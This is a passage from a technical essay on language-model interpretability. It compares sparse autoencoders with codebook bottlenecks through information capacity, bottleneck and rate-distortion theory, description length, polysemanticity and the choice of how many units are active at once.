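|---|---|---|
| Which 65 of 25,000 latents are active | 950 | about 650 |
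| Their strengths, at 7 bits each | 455 | 455 |
| Total | 1,405 | about 1,100 |

A codebook with 25,000 codes and k = 65 would carry only the first row's 650 bits, approximately. To match the SAE's 1,100 bits, it would need either about 121 active codes or, keeping k = 65, a codebook of 3.2 million codes. With 25,000 codes, one 7-bit strength adds slightly less information than one extra active code.

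The comparison depends on the choice of B. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend lowering the precision until the reconstruction error rises noticeably. In small SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, they needed only about 5 bits per strength. The strengths in the GPT-2 example would take 325 bits in total at 5 bits each, and 1,040 at 16 bits each.

GPT-2 still computes with the full hidden state, so the 1,100 bits do not limit it. But in a network retrained with a codebook, the codebook's capacity limits how much information it can pass to later layers.

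### What the cap applies to

Tamkin and colleagues call their codebooks tight bottlenecks, but the figures in their comparison are for a single codebook. In their largest model, each attention head has its own, and a head's output has 64 dimensions, not 1,024. A 4-bit version of that output would take 256 bits. A codebook with k = 8 passes on about a third as much, while one with k = 64 can pass on 555 bits, more than twice as much. Multiplying by the number of codebooks gives the capacity of a whole layer:

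| Codebooks in each layer | Bits per codebook | Bits per layer | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the MLP block, k = 100 | 804 | 804 | 0.8 |
| 16, one per attention head, k = 8 | 91 | 1,456 | 1.4 |
| 16, one per attention head, k = 64 | 555 | about 8,900 | 8.7 |

The per-layer figures are again calculated from the published settings. At k = 8, the attention codebooks can carry few bits. At k = 64, they can carry more than twice as many bits as the 4-bit vector, so it is hard to call them tight. The grouped codebooks for MLP blocks, with 16 groups and k = 64, reach the same total if each group has 10,000 codes.

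Even these totals do not limit how much information a token's hidden state can hold, because the residual stream bypasses the codebooks. The token's embedding reaches the last layer without passing through any of them. In a model with codebooks only on its attention heads, the MLP blocks also add unquantized vectors to the stream.

Only attention heads move information between tokens, so if every head has a codebook, everything a token's hidden state contains about the preceding text has come through codes. Over 24 layers at k = 8, that is at most about 35,000 bits per token. A codebook on an MLP block restricts only what that block computes, so information from other tokens can still arrive through the heads at full precision.

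The limit applies to each token separately, so a network could spread information over several positions. Tamkin and colleagues found a code for fighting that was active on the word "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel". They suspect that the network stores some information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention.

### Why the real figure is lower

Contrary to the capacity formula's assumptions, the codebook cannot select every set of k codes, and it selects some sets more often than others.

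In the worked example, d₄, d₁, d₂ and d₃ point at −90°, 0°, 37° and 127°. The two codes closest in direction to any x are neighbours on the circle, so the codebook can select only four of the six pairs, never d₁ with d₃ or d₂ with d₄.

More dimensions allow more combinations. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied the same operation in search engines, where a query vector retrieves the k documents with the most similar vectors. They consider only sets that a query can retrieve with a clear margin, meaning that every retrieved document scores at least 2γ higher than every other document. If two queries retrieve different sets with this margin, the queries themselves must lie at least 2γ apart. One can therefore put a ball of radius γ around each query without any two balls overlapping. Queries have length 1, so all the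 balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives

number of retrievable sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

For an attention head with 64 dimensions and γ = 0.1, the limit is 64 × log₂ 11 = 221 bits, well above the 91 bits of a codebook with k = 8 but far below the 555 bits of one with k = 64. At γ = 0.01, the limit rises to 426 bits. A codebook with k = 64 could therefore come close to its nominal capacity only by relying on very small differences in similarity. It could do so in principle, since it needs no margin to choose its codes, but a slight change in the hidden state would then often change which codes it selects.

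Gradient descent may fail to find arrangements that geometry allows. Weller and colleagues let an optimiser move all the query and document vectors freely, solely to make every pair of documents retrievable, and added documents until it failed. Their fitted curve gives a limit of about 1,400 documents in 64 dimensions. Codebooks have 10,000 codes and are trained for a different purpose, so some pairs of codes are probably never active together. This removes few bits of capacity unless nearly all sets are unreachable. A codebook that could select only 1% of its possible sets would lose 6.6 bits.

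Unequal use has a larger effect at k = 1. Tamkin and colleagues compare the frequencies of their codes to those of words, which roughly follow Zipf's law. If 10,000 codes followed the law exactly, with the second most common used half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, their entropy would be 9.5 bits instead of 13.3. Garg and colleagues measured a perplexity of 139 for CLVQ-VAE's 400-code codebook, which corresponds to 7.1 bits out of a possible 8.6. Their 1,200-code version has 7.5 bits out of a possible 10.2. In the network trained on the finite-state machine, the first MLP codebook uses 11 of its 10,000 codes, so it passes on at most 3.5 bits.

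The same correction applies to SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate the entropy of each latent's rounded strengths, including zero, and add up the results. If all 25,000 latents in the GPT-2 example were equally common, stating which ones are active would again take about 650 bits, and unequal frequencies lower that figure. The sum is still too high when latents occur together, because one then partly predicts another. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use entropy to count latents instead of bits. They take each latent's share of the total activation and calculate how many equally active latents would have the same entropy, which is the SAE counterpart of a codebook's perplexity.

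### The information bottleneck

Capacity limits the amount of information that gets through, but training determines which information it is. The standard theory of lossy compression, rate-distortion theory, describes this choice as a trade-off. Let X be the original and T its compressed version. The rate is the mutual information I(X;T), the number of bits by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about X on average. The distortion d(x, t) measures how bad it is to receive t in place of x. The best compression minimises

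I(X;T) + β × (average distortion)

where a larger β puts more weight on accuracy.

Somebody has to choose the distortion measure, and this decides what the compression keeps. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give the example of speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and keeps all the words, but nobody knows how to write a distortion measure for sound waves that picks out the words. Their solution is to name a second variable Y, such as the transcript, and keep whatever helps to predict it. The information bottleneck objective is to minimise

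I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

At β = 0, the best solution gives every input the same T. As β grows, T can become arbitrarily detailed. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) states this objective for language models, with the preceding text as X, the model's internal summary of it as T and the next token as Y.

Training a codebook on next-token loss comes close to solving this problem if the active codes are T. A model that predicts Y from T alone has an average loss of at least

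H(Y) − I(T;Y)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the next token. The data fix H(Y), so the only way to lower this minimum is to raise I(T;Y), the second term in the objective. The codebook takes care of the first term. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, note that I(X;T) can never exceed H(T), which in turn can never exceed the logarithm of the number of values that T can take. For a codebook, that logarithm is the capacity before rounding.

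The original objective puts a price on every bit, whereas a codebook sets a maximum and charges nothing below it. *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (2016) shows that under a limit on the number of clusters, at least one of the best solutions assigns each input to a single cluster with certainty, as a codebook does. The original method generally assigns inputs to clusters with probabilities. Strouse and Schwab also obtain firm assignments, by charging for H(T) instead of I(X;T):

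H(T) − β I(T;Y)

This is a closer match for a codebook, though a codebook still has no explicit price for H(T).

The residual stream weakens the resemblance further. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applies the theory to networks in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so later layers cannot recover what an earlier one has lost. In a codebook transformer, the residual stream can carry the same information past the codebook. Later tokens can also attend to the current one, so its codes help predict the rest of the text as well as the next token. The whole continuation would therefore be a more accurate choice of Y.

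### Rebuilding a frozen hidden state

An SAE trained on a frozen model solves an ordinary rate-distortion problem. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) defines the rate as the average number of active latents, which is only a stand-in for bits, and the distortion as the mean squared error. The problem is to find the lowest rate at a given distortion. The next token is not part of this problem, nor is it part of the objective of VQLC, the 400-code method for frozen models, which also minimises squared error.

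The difference matters when nearby hidden states have different continuations. For example, a codebook with only two codes and k = 1 might encode four equally common contexts, A to D, where the next token after each is either "yes" or "no".

| Context | Hidden state | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0.9 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.1 |
| C | (5, 0) | 0.9 |
| D | (5, 1) | 0.1 |

Grouping A with B and C with D uses exactly 1 bit and gives a mean squared error of 0.25, but both codes then predict "yes" with probability 0.5, so they carry no information about the next token. Grouping A with C and B with D also uses exactly 1 bit. It raises the error to 6.25 but keeps all 0.53 bits of information that the contexts contain about the next token. A codebook trained to rebuild the hidden states should choose the first grouping, and one trained to predict the next token should choose the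 second.

In a real model the two objectives probably agree more often than this, because the model learned its hidden states by predicting tokens. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) tracked language models during pre-training and found that the larger ones first gained information about their outputs, then discarded information about their inputs, approaching the best trade-off that the bottleneck theory allows. If a trained model has dropped much of what it does not need, rebuilding its hidden state keeps mostly useful information. But squared error can still give a lot of weight to a large difference that has little effect on the prediction.

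The loss, not the type of unit, determines whether a decomposition solves a bottleneck problem or a rate-distortion problem. *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* (2026) proposes replacing the reconstruction term of a vector quantiser with a task loss. *Gemma Scope 2* moves a few SAEs closer to a bottleneck problem with a second training phase that penalises changes in the model's predictions. Tamkin and colleagues use a next-token loss but keep a reconstruction term, which adjusts only the codes.

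### Which inputs should share a code

The bottleneck objective makes a specific prediction about which inputs end up with the same code. Tishby and colleagues show that in the best solution, the probability of assigning input x to code t is proportional to

p(t) × exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

Here p(t) is how common the code is, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction of Y based on the code is from the one based on x. The input enters this formula only through p(y|x), so two inputs with the same distribution over continuations have the same probability of receiving each code, however different they look. With firm assignments, they share a code unless there is a tie.

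A tighter bottleneck also merges inputs whose continuations are only similar. Using Strouse and Schwab's objective, suppose two equally common codes are together active on a fraction w of tokens. Replacing them with one code lowers H(T) by w bits. It also lowers I(T;Y) by w × J bits, where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average divergence of the two predictions from their mean. The merger improves the objective if

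J < 1/β

If one code predicts "yes" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8, J is 0.014 bits and the codes should merge for any β below about 70. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, J is 0.53 bits and the codes should merge only when β is below 1.9. Lowering β tightens the bottleneck, and the codes with the most similar continuations merge first.

A tight limit on an SAE leads to a different kind of merging. Mencattini and colleagues analyse simplified data in which each hidden state is a sum of independent concept directions, and find that the best SAE combines concepts that often occur together. One latent for the sum of two concepts uses one of the k places, while separate latents use two. So a unit from a tight SAE may mix concepts that appear in the same contexts, whereas a unit from a tight bottleneck may mix contexts that share only what follows them.

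The bottleneck prediction holds only if information is penalised. Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, applied the bottleneck method to sequences, with the past as X and the future as Y. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best solution groups pasts together exactly when they have the same distribution over futures. When the penalty is zero, a solution that splits one of these groups into several codes scores just as well.

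The finite-state machine of Tamkin and colleagues illustrates both points. Each of its 100 states has ten equally likely successors, chosen at random when they built the machine. Suppose state 40 is the only successor starting with a 4 for both state 18 and state 23. After "18 4" or "23 4", the next digit must be 0, which puts the machine in state 40. The two contexts therefore have identical futures, and a bottleneck that penalizes information at all should give them the same code. But the machine has only 686 possible combinations of a state and a following digit, which take 9.4 bits to tell apart, and one code from a codebook of 10,000 can carry 13.3 bits. States did share codes in the trained network, but the codebook had enough codes to keep them all separate.

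## How many units should be active at once

One active code per token is enough for the finite-state machine, but language has far more combinations of features than any codebook has codes. Suppose a token has four independent attributes, such as topic, language, grammatical role and tone, each with ten equally common values. That makes 10⁴ = 10,000 kinds of token, and the number of units needed to describe them depends on how many can be active at once.

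| Active units | What one unit stands for | Units needed | How often each is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value for all four attributes | 10,000 | 1 token in 10,000 |
| 2 | A value for each of two attributes | 200 | 1 token in 100 |
| 4 | A value for one attribute | 40 | 1 token in 10 |

Each row carries the same 13.3 bits. With one active unit, a reader looks up only one label per token, but someone must first work out 10,000 labels, each from a ten-thousandth of the text. With four active units, someone must work out only 40 labels, and a fifth attribute would add 10 more, instead of the 90,000 it would add with one active unit.

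The 40 labels help only if a reader can understand each unit separately and then combine the meanings. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this condition independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of a sum of units should be the sum of their explanations. If it fails, the reader has to study combinations, and 40 units form 780 pairs and 91,390 sets of four. SAEs and codebooks both rebuild the hidden state by adding fixed vectors, so both meet the condition as far as reconstruction goes.

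Tamkin and colleagues made k as small as they could while their networks still performed adequately. This approach assumes that fewer active units are better, but the table suggests that a very small k can make the units harder to read.

### Description length as a rule

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the number of active units and the dictionary size together, by counting bits. If one minimises only L0 at a given reconstruction error, the best solution is an enormous dictionary with one active latent. Counting bits also penalises dictionary size, because identifying an active latent takes more bits when there are more latents to choose from.

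One way to choose how many latents should be active is to minimize description length. The user sets the largest acceptable error and trains SAEs of various widths and sparsities that stay within it. The user then rounds the latents' activation strengths and picks the SAE whose latents have the smallest total entropy, which is the minimum description length.

For the GPT-2 example, Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the SAE's 1,405 bits with two extremes. One is sending the raw hidden state, which takes 5,376 bits. The other is using a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that exactly one entry is active. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so identifying a text takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 = 1,999 bits. Sending the active entry's strength takes another 7 bits, for a total of 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but its formula adds the two numbers.)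 The SAE's message is the shortest with either figure.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, by comparing SAEs that all had a mean squared error of about 0.015. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and the strengths of those latents took up most of the description length. Wide SAEs with few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the dataset, and naming the active latents took many bits. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is encouraging, but they judged the latents by eye, and people already know what the parts of handwriting should be.

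The rule gives a less desirable result for the four attributes. Each of the 40 units is active on a tenth of tokens and has an entropy of 0.469 bits, for a total of 18.8 bits. The 10,000 units for whole combinations total only 14.7 bits, so the rule selects them. The rule codes every unit separately, so it doesn't account for the ten values of an attribute excluding one another. A grouped codebook does, and takes 13.3 bits to pick one code out of ten in each of four groups, using the same 40 codes.

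The rule also leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, on the grounds that the sender does this only once. With vectors of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each, the 9,960 extra units take 163 million bits to send. Saving 4 bits per token makes up for that after about 40 million tokens, a small training set for an SAE. In general, a dictionary with one unit for each combination uses at most 1.44 bits per token more than the shortest possible message, so its main disadvantage is the size of its decoder. This disadvantage is large in the GPT-2 example, because the decoder would need an entry for every possible text.

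Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) note in *Sparse but Wrong* that the description-length rule compares only SAEs with nearly equal errors. At a fixed width, changing L0 also changes the error, so someone who has already chosen 65,000 latents cannot use the rule to decide how many should be active.

### Two overlapping features

Ayonrinde and colleagues give an example that shows the difference between activating few units and using few bits. Each hidden state is the sum of the vectors for whichever of two features, A and B, are present. One dictionary has a unit for each feature, and both units are active when both features are present. The other has three units that are never active together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for the two combined. Both dictionaries rebuild every hidden state exactly.

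The third unit always lowers L0 by the probability that A and B occur together, because it replaces two active units with one when they do. Its effect on description length depends on that probability. The figures below are calculated from their formulas, assuming each feature is present on 10% of tokens.

| A and B occur together on | Units | L0 | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 bits |
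| 1% of tokens (independent) | A alone, B alone, both | 0.19 | 0.954 bits |
| 8% of tokens | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 bits |
| 8% of tokens | A alone, B alone, both | 0.12 | 0.685 bits |

The third unit starts to pay at about 2.5% of tokens, when a quarter of the occurrences of A also include B.

The two dictionaries always contain the same information, because the active units in one determine the active units in the other. Coding the units jointly would take 0.938 bits in the independent case and 0.680 bits in the other, with either dictionary. The rule therefore selects the dictionary whose units are closest to being statistically independent. That seems sensible for interpretability, because people usually study units one at a time.

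#### Feature splitting

This kind of replacement is part of a wider pattern in large SAEs called feature splitting, in which one concept splits into several narrower latents as the dictionary grows. Some splits are useful because they capture a distinction that a smaller SAE missed, but others mostly use up latents. As an example, Ayonrinde and colleagues cite the dozens of latents that Bricken and colleagues found for the letter "P" in different contexts.

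*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of a language model's assistant, cites measurements on open SAEs that found an average of roughly 1.5 to 3 latents per concept. If a concept is present in every sample but is split evenly among 2.5 latents, each latent is active in only 40% of the samples. The study therefore uses 40% as its basic threshold for counting a latent as characteristic, because requiring nearly 100% would miss most split concepts.

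Splitting is especially likely when one concept contains another. Every bird is an animal, so an SAE can lower L0 by having one latent for birds and another for all other animals. Someone who labelled the second latent "animal" would be puzzled to find it inactive on sparrows. The alternative is a hierarchy, with one latent for "animal" and another for "bird" that can be active only when the first is. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, L0 is 0.10 with the split and 0.15 with the hierarchy. The hierarchy has the shorter description length, as Ayonrinde and colleagues show it always does, but only slightly, at 0.569 bits compared with 0.573. In a real SAE, other effects could easily hide a difference of less than 1%.

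### The price of one concept per unit

Mencattini and colleagues treat the purity of the units as a third quantity, alongside the rate (L0) and the distortion (the mean squared error). They assume that hidden states are sums of true concept directions, and define the polysemanticity of an SAE as the average over its latents of

1 − (largest squared cosine similarity between the latent and any concept)

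A latent that points exactly along one concept scores 0. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5, and an equal mixture of four scores 0.75.

Their first result is that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion. This holds for any data, because a stricter limit only leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. For the same reason, the result does not show that a stricter limit ever makes the best achievable rate or distortion worse.

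To calculate the price, they make stronger assumptions. The concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, each concept is either on or off, the SAE adds no constant vector, and each latent stands for a sum of whole concepts. For an SAE whose latents each stand for one concept, and are active only when that concept is present, it follows that

D + R = average number of active concepts

where D is the distortion and R the rate. The reason is simple bookkeeping. For each concept in a hidden state, the SAE either spends one active latent on it or leaves it out, which adds 1 to the squared error.

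This identity doesn't hold for a latent that represents a combination, because that latent removes two units of error for one unit of rate. In the example with A and B, the average number of active concepts is 0.20. When the two occur together on 8% of tokens, the dictionary with a unit for "both" has no error and an L0 of 0.12. An SAE with one concept per latent needs an L0 of 0.20, two-thirds more, for the same accuracy.

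Merging concepts can also lower the error when an SAE has too few latents to represent each concept separately. Mencattini and colleagues analyze an SAE with two latents for three concepts, A, B and C. If each latent represents a single concept, the best choice is B and C. If both latents can be active at once, replacing the latent for B with one for A + B lowers the error exactly when A and B occur together more often than B occurs without A.

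They conclude that co-occurrence causes merging, and that correlation, the cause given in earlier work, is at best a proxy for it. If A is present on 60% of inputs and B and C on 70% each, all independently, the merger is favored despite the lack of correlation. If A is present on 5% of inputs, B on 10%, and both on 4%, the merger is not favored, even though the correlation is strong (0.54). Most concepts in text are rare, so the second example is probably closer to the typical case for an SAE.

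A simulation suggests that the trade-off also holds when the directions are not perpendicular. Mencattini and colleagues placed 20 concepts in six dimensions, with about 0.6 active per sample. They trained TopK SAEs with k from 1 to 8 and varied the strength of the penalty on mixed latents. Tightening the limit on any one of the three quantities worsened what the SAEs could achieve on the other two.

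#### Testing the interpretability metrics

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers use proxy metrics for polysemanticity. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of them on published SAEs for a Gemma model. They compared pairs of SAEs in which one had an L0 and an error no higher than the other's. Their theory predicts that this SAE should be the more polysemantic of the two, so they counted how often each metric ranked the pair the other way round, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

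Three metrics did better than chance on TopK SAEs. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, was wrong on 35% of pairs. A measure of splitting was wrong on 44%, and a measure of absorption, the fault that stops the "animal" latent from activating on sparrows, was wrong on 48%. On ReLU SAEs, only the splitting measure did better than chance, and it was wrong on 41% of pairs. The most expensive metric, in which a language model judges explanations of the latents, was wrong on 89% of TopK pairs and 99% of ReLU pairs.

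These percentages may be weaker evidence about the metrics than they seem. The theory concerns the best possible SAE within each budget, not how any two particular SAEs compare. The same monotonic pattern would hold for any score, because a looser budget includes every SAE that a tighter one allows. An SAE with more active latents and a larger error may just be a worse SAE, with latents that are harder to read. The test is informative only if the trained SAEs are close to optimal, so a poor result is weak evidence against a metric.

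### What changes when k is fixed

The assumption that concepts are on or off suits a codebook well, since codes are too. But the identity between rate and distortion relies on an SAE's freedom to activate fewer latents when fewer concepts are present. A codebook activates k codes every time. If each code stands for one concept, some of the chosen codes will stand for concepts that are absent, and each of these surplus codes adds 1 to the error as well as taking up one of the k places. The identity becomes

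D + k = average number of active concepts + 2 × average number of surplus codes

For example, suppose half of all tokens contain one concept and the other half contain three. An SAE that averages two active latents per token can represent every token without error. A codebook with k = 2 adds a false concept to each one-concept token and omits a true concept from each three-concept token, so it gets one concept wrong on every token. It can reduce this error by learning filler codes with a length close to zero or codes for common combinations of concepts, but the combination codes are polysemantic in the sense defined above.

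When only one code is active per hidden state (k = 1), as in Yu and colleagues' 400-code method for frozen models, that code has to represent everything in the hidden state. A code for a single concept is then accurate only where that concept dominates.

The calculation applies less directly to the networks that Tamkin and colleagues retrain, because their hidden states can change during training. A network with k = 8 may learn to represent roughly eight features at each location, so there is no correct number, fixed before retraining, for the codebook to match. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their codes hold several features. They suggest using larger codebooks or letting k vary with the input and the position, but are unsure whether either would solve the problem.

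### When L0 is wrong

For a frozen model, there may well be a correct number of active units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial hidden states whose true features they chose. One small example had five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so an average of two were active at once (a true L0 of 2). The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each absorbed some of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, these latents absorbed a negative amount of it, and when there was no correlation, the features stayed separate.

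Negative mixing is a particular concern for language, where most pairs of topics seldom occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of "not Harry Potter".

The larger example had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average.

- At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the true features.
- At 18, some latents became mixtures but many were still correct.
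- At 5, every latent was affected.

At a low L0, an SAE can reach a lower training loss with incorrect features than with the true ones. With L0 limited to 5, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting error against L0, and at a low L0 such a plot would rank the correct SAE below the incorrect one.

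Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that whenever some inputs have more active features than the SAE allows active latents, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Their example has two features of equal strength and allows only one active latent at a time. The first feature is present alone on 40% of inputs, both are present on 40%, and neither is present on 20%. With one latent per feature, the SAE misses the second feature whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.4. Tilting the first latent towards the second feature, in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, while keeping the other latent fixed on the second feature, cuts the error to 0.154. If both latents could move, one for the first feature and one for the sum of the two would give zero error, which is the same solution as the unit for "both" in the earlier example.

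Their experiments link mixing to correlation, whereas Mencattini and colleagues argue that only co-occurrence matters. The constant vector in the decoder may explain the difference. The theory omits this vector, but a trained SAE can use it to supply each feature's average contribution. The latents can then improve the reconstruction only by capturing deviations from the average, and correlation measures how those deviations vary together.

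It also matters whether L0 rises or falls during training. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 20 and lowered it to the correct 11, the SAE learned the true features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Cheng and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues use schedules that tighten sparsity over training, which is the safer direction.

#### Evidence from language models

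Real models come with no list of true features to check against, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix in the same features have similar directions, which raises this average. In the 50-feature example, it was lowest at the true L0.

In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained at a range of L0 values on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked at about the same L0. The estimated correct L0 at layer 12 of Gemma was 200 to 250. Most of the open SAEs surveyed have an L0 below 100.

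*Qwen-Scope* uses an L0 of 50 or 100, and the recommended L0 for one of the Gemma 3 models is 30 to 60, so both also fall below that range. But these are different models, and the right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, and some mixing remained.

The measure is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one. For layer 5 of Gemma, the curve's lowest point lies somewhere in a long, almost flat stretch above 200. The measure also agrees less well with the probing results at high L0. It relies on the true features being close to perpendicular, so if related concepts have similar directions in a real model, some similarity between latents would be correct. The agreement with probing is reasonably good evidence for about 200 in these models,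 but it comes from a few layers of two small models.

If the figure of 200 active latents per token is right, the original difficulty returns, because that is a lot for a person to read. The figure also changes the comparison with codebooks, since the k = 8 model of Tamkin and colleagues has 128 active codes in each layer, which is closer to 200 than to 8.

### Letting the number vary

Any single number for all tokens is a compromise. BatchTopK and JumpReLU both let the number vary between tokens, but only JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that some latents appeared to have become purer and others more mixed, a sign that the SAE was too sparse for some latents and not sparse enough for others. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at high L0. In the 50-feature example, JumpReLU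 SAEs reached an L0 close to the true value of 11 under a wide range of penalties.

*AdaptiveK* (2025) sets k separately for each hidden state. A linear probe, fitted by ridge regression, first scores how complex the input is. Rescaling the score to a number c between 0 and 1 gives

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + e^(−s(c − 0.5)))

where s controls how steeply k rises. With a minimum of 20, a maximum of 100 and s = 6, for instance, the simplest inputs get 24 latents, average ones 60 and the most complex 96. One training run then covers a range of sparsities that would otherwise require several SAEs. The weakness is that the probe measures complexity, and a complex passage need not contain more features at every token.

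Another design, published by Lee and colleagues in 2025, keeps adding latents until their combined length is close to that of the hidden state. If the features are perpendicular, the design should stop at about the right number of latents. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, it tends to produce a much higher L0 than people usually consider practical.

One method tries to find the best average number of active latents, called L0, automatically during training. It starts with a high L0 and lowers it for as long as the similarity between latents keeps falling. This worked very well on artificial data. On language models it needed a lot of tuning, because the similarity changes little near the best L0 and responds to a change in L0 only after many training steps, so the search easily overshoots.

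Tamkin and colleagues only suggest a variable k for codebooks. One could, for example, keep only those of the top eight codes whose similarity to the hidden state exceeds a threshold. With 10,000 codes, allowing any number up to eight instead of exactly eight would raise the bottleneck's capacity by only about a thousandth of a bit, and it would avoid adding surplus codes to simple tokens.

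## Graded strengths or simple presence

Even with a variable k, each code would still add the same vector whenever it is active. The cleanest test of how this fixed strength helps or hurts would keep the number of active units constant and change only whether their strength can vary.

### Features as points

Tamkin and colleagues contrast two views of how a network represents features. If features are directions, the network moves the hidden state along one, and the distance reflects how strong the feature is or how likely it is to be present. If features are points, the network either adds a fixed vector or doesn't. They raise three objections to the view that features are directions.

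A single direction can hold several features. Let x be the position along it. A later layer can detect one feature when x is positive and another when x is negative, and it can also divide the positive side into bands. For example, among x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7, the largest is x when x is below 1, 2x − 1 when x is between 1 and 2, and 5x − 7 when x is above 2. A network that picks out the largest can therefore treat low, medium and high values of x as three unrelated features.

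Intermediate strengths are also ambiguous. If a feature has a strength of 0.52, or is stronger than it is on 90% of inputs, a reader can't tell whether it is present. A higher strength could mean either greater confidence that the feature is present or more of the feature in the input.

The remaining complaint about graded strengths is that a network might pass important information through many small activations that a reader ignores. The units would then look interpretable even though the reader had missed part of the computation. In a codebook, by contrast, a code that is off contributes nothing.

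### How far the complaints apply to current SAEs

Information hidden in latents that are supposed to be off is no longer much of a problem. ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all set inactive latents to exactly zero, although training a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty can leave many small positive values. The exact strengths of active latents can still carry information that a reader misses by checking only which latents are active. That reader would treat strengths of 0.52 and 0.57 alike, even though they add different vectors to the reconstruction.

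SAE latents cannot be negative, so features on opposite sides of zero need separate latents. A single latent can still respond to different things at different strengths. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a TopK unit that seems to respond to documentation inside Python code across the top 70% of its range. At lower strengths it responds to a wide range of text without code, which an explanation based on the strongest examples would miss.

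A value of 0.52 is ambiguous in an SAE because training sets the JumpReLU threshold by trading error against sparsity, and that threshold need not match the point at which a person would call the concept present. Codebooks have a similar problem at an earlier step, when they select codes by cosine similarity, which is also graded. A code that barely makes the top eight joins the sum at full size, while the ninth contributes nothing. The reader sees only which codes were selected, so borderline cases look the same as clear ones.

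### Rebuilding a scale from fixed values

Sentiment, confidence and quantity come in degrees. Suppose a feature takes every value from 0 to 1 equally often. One SAE latent can represent it exactly. A codebook with one active code has to divide the range into n equal intervals, one for each code, and replace each value with the midpoint of its interval. The error is spread evenly between −1/(2n) and 1/(2n), so the mean squared error is 1/(12n²).

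| Codes | Values they stand for | Mean squared error | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4, 3/4 | 0.0208 | 75% |
| 4 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | 0.0052 | 94% |
| 8 | 1/16, 3/16, …, 15/16 | 0.0013 | 98% |

Four codes may be enough in practice, since the GPT-2 SAE discussed earlier explains only 93% of the variance in the hidden states. However, the number of codes needed multiplies if one code has to cover several scales at once, as it did for the token with four attributes.

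The error also depends on how the strengths are distributed, and a codebook adds little error for features that are nearly all-or-nothing. If a feature is 0 half of the time and otherwise lies between 0.9 and 1, two codes at 0 and 0.95 have a mean squared error of 0.0004, a fiftieth of the error for two codes in the table.

Selection by cosine similarity can still use different codes for different levels of a feature, even though it ignores length. A hidden state usually contains other things besides the feature, so a stronger feature also changes the vector's direction. If the rest of the hidden state is (1, 0) and the feature adds (0, s), selection switches from the code at (1, 0.25) to the one at (1, 0.75) when s reaches 0.48, close to the ideal 0.5. If the hidden state contained only the feature, its cosine similarity to each code would be the same at every level.

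#### Several codes per feature, and several features per code

Tamkin and colleagues share the worry about graded features, but reply that a network can give different codes to different levels, or activate more codes at the same token or at nearby ones. Combining codes can represent many levels with few codes. For example, three pairs of codes could be worth 0 or 1/2, 0 or 1/4, and 1/16 or 3/16, with one code active from each pair. Their sums are the eight values in the last row of the table, so six codes can represent what would otherwise take eight. Each further pair would cut the mean squared error to a quarter of its previous value.

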